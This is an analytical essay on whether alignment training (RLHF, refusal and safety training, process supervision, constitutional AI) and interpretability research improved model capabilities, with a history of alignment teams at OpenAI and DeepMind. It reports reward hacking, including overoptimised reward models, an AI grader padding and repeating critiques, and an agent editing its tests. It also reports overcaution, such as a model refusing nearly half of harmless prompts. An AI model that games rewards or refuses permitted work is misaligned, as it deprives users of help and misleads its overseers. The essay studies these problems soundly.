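To tell whether RLHF added ability or made existing ability easier to use, researchers have to try hard to draw that ability out of the original model by other means. Suppose a model solves 40 of 200 hard problems before RLHF and 90 after it. The researchers go back to the original model and give it the best prompts they can devise, many attempts at each problem, and a little fine-tuning on easy problems that show only what an answer should look like. If it then solves 88, RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to use. If it stays near 45, RLHF probably added something, though the researchers may not have tried hard enough. The answers must be hard to guess, since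 otherwise many attempts would produce some successes by luck.

The InstructGPT researchers ran a modest version of part of this experiment by putting examples before requests to GPT-3. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples, and they used a reward model to select the best. The examples closed part of the gap between the models, reducing InstructGPT's share of preferred answers from 85% to 71%. More effort might have closed more of it. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. GPT-3 could do both with careful prompting, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly taught InstructGPT to apply abilities it already had.

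After RLHF, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter code model solved more HumanEval problems than the original model, even when each had up to 100 attempts per problem. But when the researchers put a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt, it did slightly better than the RLHF model. So the original model already had the ability, even though repeated attempts, which should have revealed most of what it could do, had failed to show it.

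Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of the training, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved from their starting point. A similar pattern appears without this training if one has the model write several answers and keeps the best. Bai and colleagues conjectured that training within this range might only make existing behaviour more frequent, while new skills might show up as a departure from the pattern. They called the underlying question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

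The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some post-training changes a model's refusals and other visible responses more readily than its knowledge and reasoning. Experiments on the internals of particular models fit the hypothesis, but they do not establish that post-training affects only style or always leaves reasoning unchanged.

The evidence suggests that RLHF, as OpenAI and Anthropic practised it in 2022, made models' existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones. Someone who measures capabilities by what ordinary users get out of a model will therefore see capabilities increase partly because of alignment training.

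### Helpfulness training and refusal training

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. The model therefore became better at following users' instructions, whether or not its developers would have wanted it to. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful (an average of 0.20 against 0.23 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1) and more toxic text when told to be offensive (0.40 against 0.29).

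Refusal training teaches a model to turn some requests down. This can serve what the developer or society wants over what a particular user wants, so there is no reason to expect it to make the model more useful to that user. How much it reduces the model's usefulness depends mainly on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Bai and colleagues could observe the conflict because they had collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Reward models trained on both did well on both, and the trade-off was smaller in larger ones. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only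 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one.

Some early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. According to the researchers, this happened because a model can score well on harmlessness by recognising a sensitive topic and saying that it can't answer, whereas a helpful reply takes knowledge and skill. Their data made this worse because crowdworkers had marked the more harmful reply in the hostile conversations, which showed what to avoid but little about what a very good reply would look like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

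Anthropic separated helpfulness from harmlessness in its next study, *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers first trained purely helpful models and then looked for ways to make them harmless as well. For comparison, they trained other models on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. When a study reports only the combined effect of "alignment training", a gain from helpfulness training can hide a loss from refusals.

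### Safety training in reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In experiments on these models, "safety alignment" usually means refusal training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, the responses were direct refusals after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. In the other, which used a dataset called SafeChain, the responses included long reasoning about each question. The study measured accuracy on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

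| Stage of training | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training made the model far more accurate but also far more likely to give harmful answers, so capabilities improved while this aspect of alignment got worse. Training it to refuse directly then almost eliminated harmful answers, but left it less accurate than it had been before reasoning training. Training on the SafeChain dataset instead removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

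Two other reasoning models built on the same base gave mixed results. With SafeChain, DeepSeek's model lost only one point on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but the reduction in harmful answers was also smaller, from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The experiment is too limited to support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable if developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. The safety stage included no reasoning problems. Practicing them might have preserved the model's skill, since practice of that kind repaired most of InstructGPT's losses. The direct refusals also taught the model to stop thinking after a few words, which is a bad habit for solving math problems. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, so the drop from 40%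 to 30% on it after SafeChain amounts to three questions.

The measure of harm is also crude. One of the paper's examples of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but no longer produced the right word.

Later work has tried to lower the tax. Huang and colleagues had guessed that SafeChain did little damage to DeepSeek's model because its text, written by a related DeepSeek model, resembled what the model would write itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method in which the model generates its own safety examples, and reports favourable trade-offs for models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other approaches, including safety training that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Better reasoning alone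 does not seem to make a model safe. In experiments for *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models did well on standard reasoning tests but much worse on safety than models with reasoning training aimed at safety.

Sun and colleagues address the conflict between safety and reasoning during training. Their method rewards safe responses and correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems in the same run. At each step, it calculates one change to the model's parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would undo the reasoning change. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the safety change would raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1, while the reasoning change would raise the second by 1. The method keeps the increase in the first parameter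 and drops the decrease in the second. This fully protects reasoning only when the steps are very small. Steps of realistic size can still do some damage, and the researchers prove an upper limit on it.

They tested the method on reasoning models from DeepSeek. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion models improved slightly on the general tests. The 7-billion model lost six points on one of the two coding tests, however. In a run without the step that resolves conflicts, it lost only one point more on that test and about two and a half on a mathematics test. Practice on reasoning problems may therefore explain much of why the model kept its general abilities.

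A larger drawback of the safety training was that the model refused more harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them, and the safety-trained model refused 47.7%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless examples to the training data, and refusals fell to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. The safety scores in their main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7%.

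These prompts are deliberately tricky, so an ordinary user would get fewer refusals. Even so, the claim to have eliminated the safety tax holds at best for mathematics, coding and knowledge. Much of the remaining burden fell on people with innocent questions, whom the definition of the tax leaves out.

### Training against false statements and cheating

A model that invents fewer facts is more useful for most purposes, so reliability training might be expected to have a negative alignment tax. This was partly true of InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3 added information that wasn't in the prompt 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. OpenAI had told contractors to consider truthfulness, but the training combined it with everything else they valued in an answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect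 of training for truthfulness.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, partly separates truth from usefulness by measuring how many answers are true and how many are both true and informative. With an ordinary prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of the questions, and the model with RLHF alone did so for 75%. When told to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the RLHF model gave true answers to 88% of the questions, but only 38% were also informative. A smaller RLHF model, with 6 billion parameters, reached 93% true and 19% informative under the same instruction. A score based only on the absence of false statements would rate these models very highly, although most of their answers would be of little use.

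Adding pretraining text to InstructGPT's training repaired its scores on standard tests but made it less truthful. With the ordinary prompt, the share of true answers fell from 76% to 71% in the largest model and from 55% to 30% in the smallest, which put the smallest slightly below GPT-3 of the same size. Pretraining text contains many misconceptions, which may explain the drop, though the paper doesn't test this explanation. In the smallest model, at least, the change reduced the losses in reading and translation but also undid much of the alignment that the training had achieved.

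Human judges can also make a model too cautious or too confident. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly because they had told contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, and one of the company's reward models scored a polished but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

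A language model that learns to raise its reward model score without giving responses people prefer is exploiting the score, like the programming agent that edits its tests. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on the first and used the second as an independent check. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave increasingly higher scores than the second, so some of the apparent improvement was not real.

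To fix this, they collected new comparisons every week from the latest versions of the assistant and retrained on them. In a test with equal amounts of data and the same settings, crowdworkers preferred the assistant whose training included the newer comparisons. Making the reward harder to exploit may have made the product better, but the newer data also contained better replies to learn from, and the test does not separate the two effects.

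A safety score can mislead in the same way if it covers only the final answer. Sun and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with a single reward for safe responses and another with separate rewards for its reasoning, its answer and the agreement between them. Both gave safe final answers about 99% of the time on a test that also examines the reasoning. But the first model's reasoning passed in only 27% of cases, compared with 78% for the second.

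Neither InstructGPT nor Anthropic's assistant was trained on tasks where it could tamper with an automatic test, so these results give only indirect evidence about training against that kind of cheating. The measured effect of such training on capability would depend on what researchers count. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 programming tasks, 45 of them honestly and 15 by editing the tests. After training against cheating, it passes 50, all honestly. Its test score has fallen by ten points, which looks like an alignment tax, but its users now have five more working programs. To detect that improvement, researchers would need a second set of tests that the agent can neither see nor change.

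## Whether oversight and interpretability research was later used to build stronger models

Measuring a model before and after training shows what a method did to that model, but not what other developers do with the method after reading about it. A technique developed to check an AI's reasoning might, a few years later, help build a much stronger AI.

The evidence that oversight and interpretability research was later used to build stronger models varies in strength. A link is documented if the later developers say they used the method, or if their design plainly contains it. It is plausible if the method would have helped them and they could have known about it, but they have not said they used it. It is absent if there is no sign of use, or if they tried the method and dropped it.

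### Feedback on reasoning steps

Language models usually solve mathematics problems by writing out a series of steps. Outcome supervision rewards any solution with the right final answer, even one that reached it through bad reasoning. Process supervision gives feedback on each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) compared process supervision, which rewards each reasoning step, with outcome supervision, which rewards the final answer. They argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. They also expected process supervision to produce reasoning that people can follow. They had an engineering motive too, since step labels identify exactly where a solution goes wrong when training a reward model.

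Their labelers read solutions by a model based on GPT-4 and marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, in most cases stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model then learned to predict the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

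Four steps that each have a probability of 0.98 give a score of 0.92. If the probability of one step falls to 0.30, the score drops to 0.28, even though the other three steps are still at 0.98.

The researchers tested the step-trained reward model by having it choose among 1,860 solutions that the GPT-4-based model had written for each of 500 difficult problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On more than 200 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the step-trained model was correct on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

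The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, which could have explained the gap. So the researchers ran a second comparison, training much smaller models on identical solutions. They used the large reward model trained on step-level labels as the labeler, because human labelers would have cost too much. Process supervision still performed better at every amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. But their experiment graded each chosen solution only by its final answer, so it measured the capability side of that claim and not whether the reasoning was sounder. The researchers also did not use step rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether such training makes a model safer or more capable.

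An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, on grade-school problems, is better evidence for the safety side. As Lightman and colleagues describe it, process supervision made the model less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning, while final accuracy stayed about the same. Process supervision therefore improved alignment in that study without improving capability. Lightman and colleagues think the accuracy gain appears only with much more step-level feedback.

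Other researchers soon treated the method as a way to improve models' capabilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among improvements made after pretraining, and puts its advantage over outcome supervision at about 8%. Several groups then removed the human labelers. According to *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024), methods such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM estimate the quality of each step by random sampling. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in six of eight continuations from step three but in none from step four, step four probably contains the mistake.

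Automatic labels are cheap, but using them removes much of the safety argument. A step counts as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse it. Automatic labelling spread most easily, and it provides detailed feedback without the human judgement that was supposed to make such feedback safer.

### Step rewards and today's reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described the training of a reasoning model in unusual detail, and its account suggests that today's reasoning models did not come from this work.

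*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For each question the model writes 16 solutions. A program gives each one a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format, and training uses the difference from the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

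If all 16 solutions have the right format and four are correct, each correct one gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes everything in a correct solution more likely, including any bad step that didn't make the answer wrong. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's engineers tried step rewards early in the project, and they give three reasons for abandoning them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because human labeling is too slow and automatic labels may be poor. Finally, they write that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up takes more compute and complicates the rest of the training process. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*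 (2025) gives an example of such hacking, in which a model can earn high step rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

So R1's training did not use process supervision. In experiments, though, process supervision has helped with choosing among finished solutions, and DeepSeek's engineers agree that step-trained reward models do this well. They also caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work. One company's abandoned attempt is modest evidence about the method, but R1 is strong evidence that a developer can build a capable reasoning model without it.

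The link is plausible for OpenAI's own reasoning models, because the company had the labels and the reward model, and Lightman and colleagues called training the answering model with reinforcement learning "a natural next step". But OpenAI has not published how it rewarded those models in comparable detail.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which is the kind of fault process supervision was meant to prevent. For R1, the finished model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, which is a small positive alignment tax.

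### What a citation can prove

*DeepSeek-R1* cites Lightman and colleagues' safety research, but none of the citations shows that process supervision made R1 better. The report cites them for the step rewards that it dropped, as related work, and as the source of the 500 test problems on which R1 scores 97.3%. Someone who only counted citations might therefore list R1 as a model built on their research.

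*Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) uses the same paper differently, citing the OpenAI result to support checking intermediate steps in a system that answers questions about financial reports. A checker validates the arithmetic and sources while the system runs. The system applies the same idea, but the citation doesn't show that its designers got it from OpenAI, since checking the arithmetic in a financial answer is an obvious precaution.

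A citation shows that the later researchers knew of the earlier work by the time they finished writing. A chain of citations shows how an idea could have spread, but not how much it contributed or what the researchers would have done without it. A missing citation shows even less, because companies use many methods they never write about.

A developer's stated reasons are better evidence. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs how R1 was developed from the reasons given in DeepSeek's report, including those for the failed attempts, which a list of the methods used in the final model would omit. But developers write such accounts afterwards and may make the process look more orderly than it was. The best evidence would come from building the later system with and without the borrowed idea, but researchers seldom have a reason to run that experiment.

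### AI feedback in place of human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers said they expected AI systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks, and wanted ways to supervise them without people having to judge everything. They also wanted the principles behind a model's behaviour to be open to inspection, and the assistant to explain its refusals instead of evading questions. Another aim, which would appeal to any developer, was to change a model's objectives without waiting for new human labels.

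The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises its answer according to a written principle and revises it. The developer fine-tunes a model on the revised answers. That model then writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and an AI judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle. The developer uses these judgements to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, about ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF typically needs, but people still judged helpfulness.

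To see whether an AI could do the judging, the researchers wrote 438 comparisons in which one answer was more helpful, honest or harmless than the other. Larger language models picked the better answer more often, and writing out their reasoning before choosing helped them considerably. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would judge about as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

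Crowdworkers then found the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the earlier human feedback had rewarded evasion.

The researchers had used AI feedback to reduce harm. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated list of projects meant to serve both fields, still treats it as an open question whether such feedback could also improve the general quality of answers.

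DeepSeek has since used AI feedback for that purpose. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes fixed rules for problems with checkable answers and a learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing. According to the report, DeepSeek used the constitutional AI approach for these broader tasks, with the model's own votes as feedback, and this significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations.

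R1's training also used AI judgements for helpfulness, which Anthropic had left to people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers to the same request four times, with their order shuffled because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and used the remaining 66,000 to train a reward model for general requests.

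It is hard to tell how much this improved R1. On ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. But R1 also had supervised fine-tuning on written examples, and DeepSeek had collected its AI judgements using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the gain may reflect what AI judges score highly. The last stage of training, which combined these rewards with more practice on checkable problems, only raised R1's success rate on hard programming problems from 33.2% to 34.4%.

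DeepSeek also had to limit the AI-derived reward to the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against it could teach the model to exploit it.

### Grading work that has no checkable answer

A program can check a number or run code, but it can't grade an essay or a research plan. DeepSeek's engineers found that an AI grader works well when it can compare a short answer with a reference answer, but much less well on long or open-ended writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion. They also wrote that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on a reliable reward. Better grading would therefore let developers use the same kind of training on many more tasks.

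One approach is to give the grader a written rubric. For advice to a parent about a child's fever, a rubric might award three points for asking the child's age, four for naming the warning signs and three for giving a safe dose. An answer that does only the first two gets seven out of ten. The grader makes several fairly easy judgements instead of one vague one, and people can read the rubric and object to it. But a model can learn to mention everything on the list while still giving poor advice.

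A constitutional principle works much like a very short rubric, so a link from Anthropic's work to grading with rubrics is plausible. But the resemblance alone is weak evidence, because teachers graded essays with rubrics long before language models existed.

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a method that combines AI graders with feedback on individual steps. Language models check each step of a mathematical solution against the problem and the earlier valid steps. This could catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer without human labelers, as long as the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

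AI graders can also learn to game their rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI grader wrote critiques of answers and earned a process reward when they resembled human critiques. At first, the reward depended on how many of the human points the grader covered, so the grader learned to produce a large number of critiques, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. After long training, the grader began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

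The developers then added an instruction to check for repetition first. Like the detector for the programming agent that edits its tests, this instruction covers only a kind of cheating they had already noticed. It may still make the grader more useful for training stronger models.

Ngo predicts that this will be the usual pattern. In *What just happened?* (2026), he suggests that scalable oversight for tasks nobody can currently verify "might be the next big capabilities bottleneck". He expects most of this work to produce valuable training data for current models, but not to become reliable enough to oversee much more capable ones. He also sees *Constitutional AI* as an early step towards Anthropic having AIs check AI behaviour, and thinks the company should instead have designed principled ways for people to verify that behaviour.

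DeepSeek's training worked best on tasks where it could check answers and ran into trouble on others, which supports the first part of the forecast. The second part is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers said success would require the supervising AI to become more capable along with the AI it supervises and to stay aligned itself. If both conditions hold, the same graders could help with training and oversight. If the supervising AI does not stay aligned, developers could still get stronger models for a while from graders that miss the most important failures.

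### Induction heads and a rival to the transformer

Interpretability research does not train models, so it contributes less directly to building stronger ones. The best-documented case begins with a small mechanism inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier parts of a text.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. This mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The first records, at each word, which word came before it. The second searches those records for the current word, "Mr", and copies the word that followed it earlier.

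The researchers hoped that studying models' internal workings would help people fix present safety problems and anticipate future ones. They were particularly interested in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, because it makes the model's behaviour harder to predict after a long text. They proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of their in-context learning ability. The evidence for large models was mostly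 correlational, and the researchers called their overall case circumstantial.

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), mostly at Stanford, used the idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to try to improve state space models, which carry a running summary of a text instead of looking back at all of it. These models process long texts efficiently but predicted language less well than transformers. To find out why, the group used two toy tasks. In one, taken from the work on induction heads, a model must recall what followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. In the other, associative recall, which comes from a 2016 paper, a model given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" should answer "2".

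Existing state space models did badly on both, so the group designed a layer called H3 to supply what they lacked. Its core is

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three signals computed from the input and $\odot$ multiplies them element by element. The shift part remembers the last few symbols. When the previous symbol was "a", the inner multiplication lets the "2" through, and the diagonal part stores it. The outer multiplication releases it when "a" appears again.

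The table shows the accuracy of small two-layer models on the toy tasks, and the perplexity on web text of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, expressed roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
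| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers. With two ordinary attention layers added, it beat the transformer by 1.0 point. The rival design had failed the toy tasks without attention, but with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The H3 layer therefore accounts for only that 0.2-point difference. The toy tasks are also an imperfect guide, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both of them but worse on real text.

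The advantage persisted in larger models. At 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. On a set of language tasks without worked examples, it averaged 56.8%, compared with 54.6% for GPT-Neo and 55.5% for another public model. Different groups trained these models, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that speed comes from the running summary, not induction heads.

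Fu and colleagues document the link from induction heads to H3, naming the source of the task and explaining how it shaped the layer. Tri Dao, one of the two lead researchers, later co-developed Mamba, a better-known state space design that builds on H3. It is less clear that the interpretability work was necessary. Associative recall was already six years old and reveals the same weakness, so the group might have found that weakness anyway. A large effect on the leading commercial models is at most plausible, because transformers could already do what H3 was designed to imitate.

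### Whether to publish interpretability research

People who would restrict publication can cite H3 as a warning. Anthropic's researchers published an account of why transformers work well, and within a year engineers with no stated interest in safety had used it to design a competing architecture. Many more people work on making models stronger than on making them safe, so a finding that is equally useful to both groups may be used far more to make models stronger. Publication is also irreversible. The danger should grow as interpretability succeeds, because a thorough understanding of how a model reasons would probably suggest larger improvements than one small mechanism did.

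One argument for publishing is that the gains so far have been modest. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. Olsson and colleagues deliberately published inconclusive evidence so that others could build on it, and others did. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer models on artificial sequences with their induction heads switched off. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model still did better than chance, which suggests that larger models may have other ways to do the task.

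Theorists have also worked out how induction heads form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds, for example, that they emerge more slowly when the training texts are longer. Secret research would not have had any of this help, and a safety method based on a mistake nobody has caught could be worse than no method. Ngo condemns much of what companies have called alignment research, but he considers the early work of Anthropic's interpretability team scientifically valuable.

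In 2018, MIRI made its new research private by default, releasing results only when it decided to. It wanted to avoid advancing capabilities and to let its researchers pursue ideas without first asking whether each was safe to share. The policy can prevent cases like H3, a language model architecture that drew on published interpretability research, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether MIRI's research was dangerous, useful or wrong.

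Much of the disagreement is about whether a given finding is more useful for building models or for checking them. A tool that detects when a finished model is lying helps a network designer less than an explanation of why one design learns faster than another. Researchers could publish the tool freely and share the explanation only with a few trusted colleagues, who could at least look for errors. The work on induction heads would have been hard to classify in advance. It described a mechanism in existing models and proposed no new design, and its use to engineers became clear only after Fu and colleagues turned it into a test that rival designs failed.

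## What alignment teams built at three laboratories, and whether it would have happened anyway

Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped build stronger models themselves, whereas the engineers who designed H3 took an idea from other people's published research. In *What just happened?*, Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues that these researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade, and that their arguments let all three companies push towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety". He says that people who promised to advance alignment more than capabilities often did the opposite, and defended themselves with convenient guesses about what would have happened without them. He doesn't claim to know that they made the world worse.

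Papers and first-hand accounts can show who built what, but not what other people would have built instead. Some of Ngo's evidence is also second-hand. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he was not at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3 or at DeepMind when it built its first RLHF chatbot. For those events he relies on what colleagues told him and on two books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

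### OpenAI

Christiano (2023) gives a first-hand history of RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered a demonstration in which a program would replace the human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The project succeeded beyond his expectations.

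Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he and Alec Radford, one of the two main people behind GPT-1, built a prototype in mid-2017 on an older type of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time, planning to start with RLHF and go on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. The team had to build a lot of new infrastructure for training language models, which it did while colleagues were developing GPT-2.

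Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. His team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members then applied it under Ryan Lowe, which led to InstructGPT. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Christiano, also describes him as having run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike replaced him. Critics and defenders of this work agree that alignment researchers developed RLHF for language models and brought it close to use in products.

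It is less clear who wanted the models to be larger. Ngo writes that Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, and justified it in significant part as a help to alignment research. He quotes Hao's report that Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, and Irving's recollection, in Mallaby's book, that the team struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei made the remark to Hao at the time, so the safety argument was not invented afterwards. Mallaby lists Christiano with Amodei and Irving as favouring aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2.

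Ngo has retracted one claim about Amodei. He had contrasted people who kept dangerous ideas to themselves with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and compute. A commenter under *What just happened?* pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author. The essay still includes a milder passage that treats the paper's release as a sign that Amodei had no coherent plan. The correction matters because much of the essay infers motives from outcomes in the same way.

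In 2021 John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, was leading work on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team independently remembers colleagues making the same argument, and remembers telling everyone involved that it was obviously bad.

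ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, reportedly grew out of WebGPT. Ngo understands second-hand that it inherited much of the code, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". He doesn't clearly remember whether anyone defended the launch on safety grounds, but he expects the team thought someone else would do it if they didn't.

### DeepMind

When Ngo arrived at DeepMind, the few people there who were thinking seriously about human-level AI mostly believed that it would need a body, if only a simulated one. One team trained AI systems to control characters in virtual worlds. In 2019 Ngo, Leike and a colleague on the safety team were using imitation and RLHF to train similar characters to follow spoken or written instructions. DeepMind's safety researchers therefore already knew how to use RLHF, but the company's leaders paid relatively little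 attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2.

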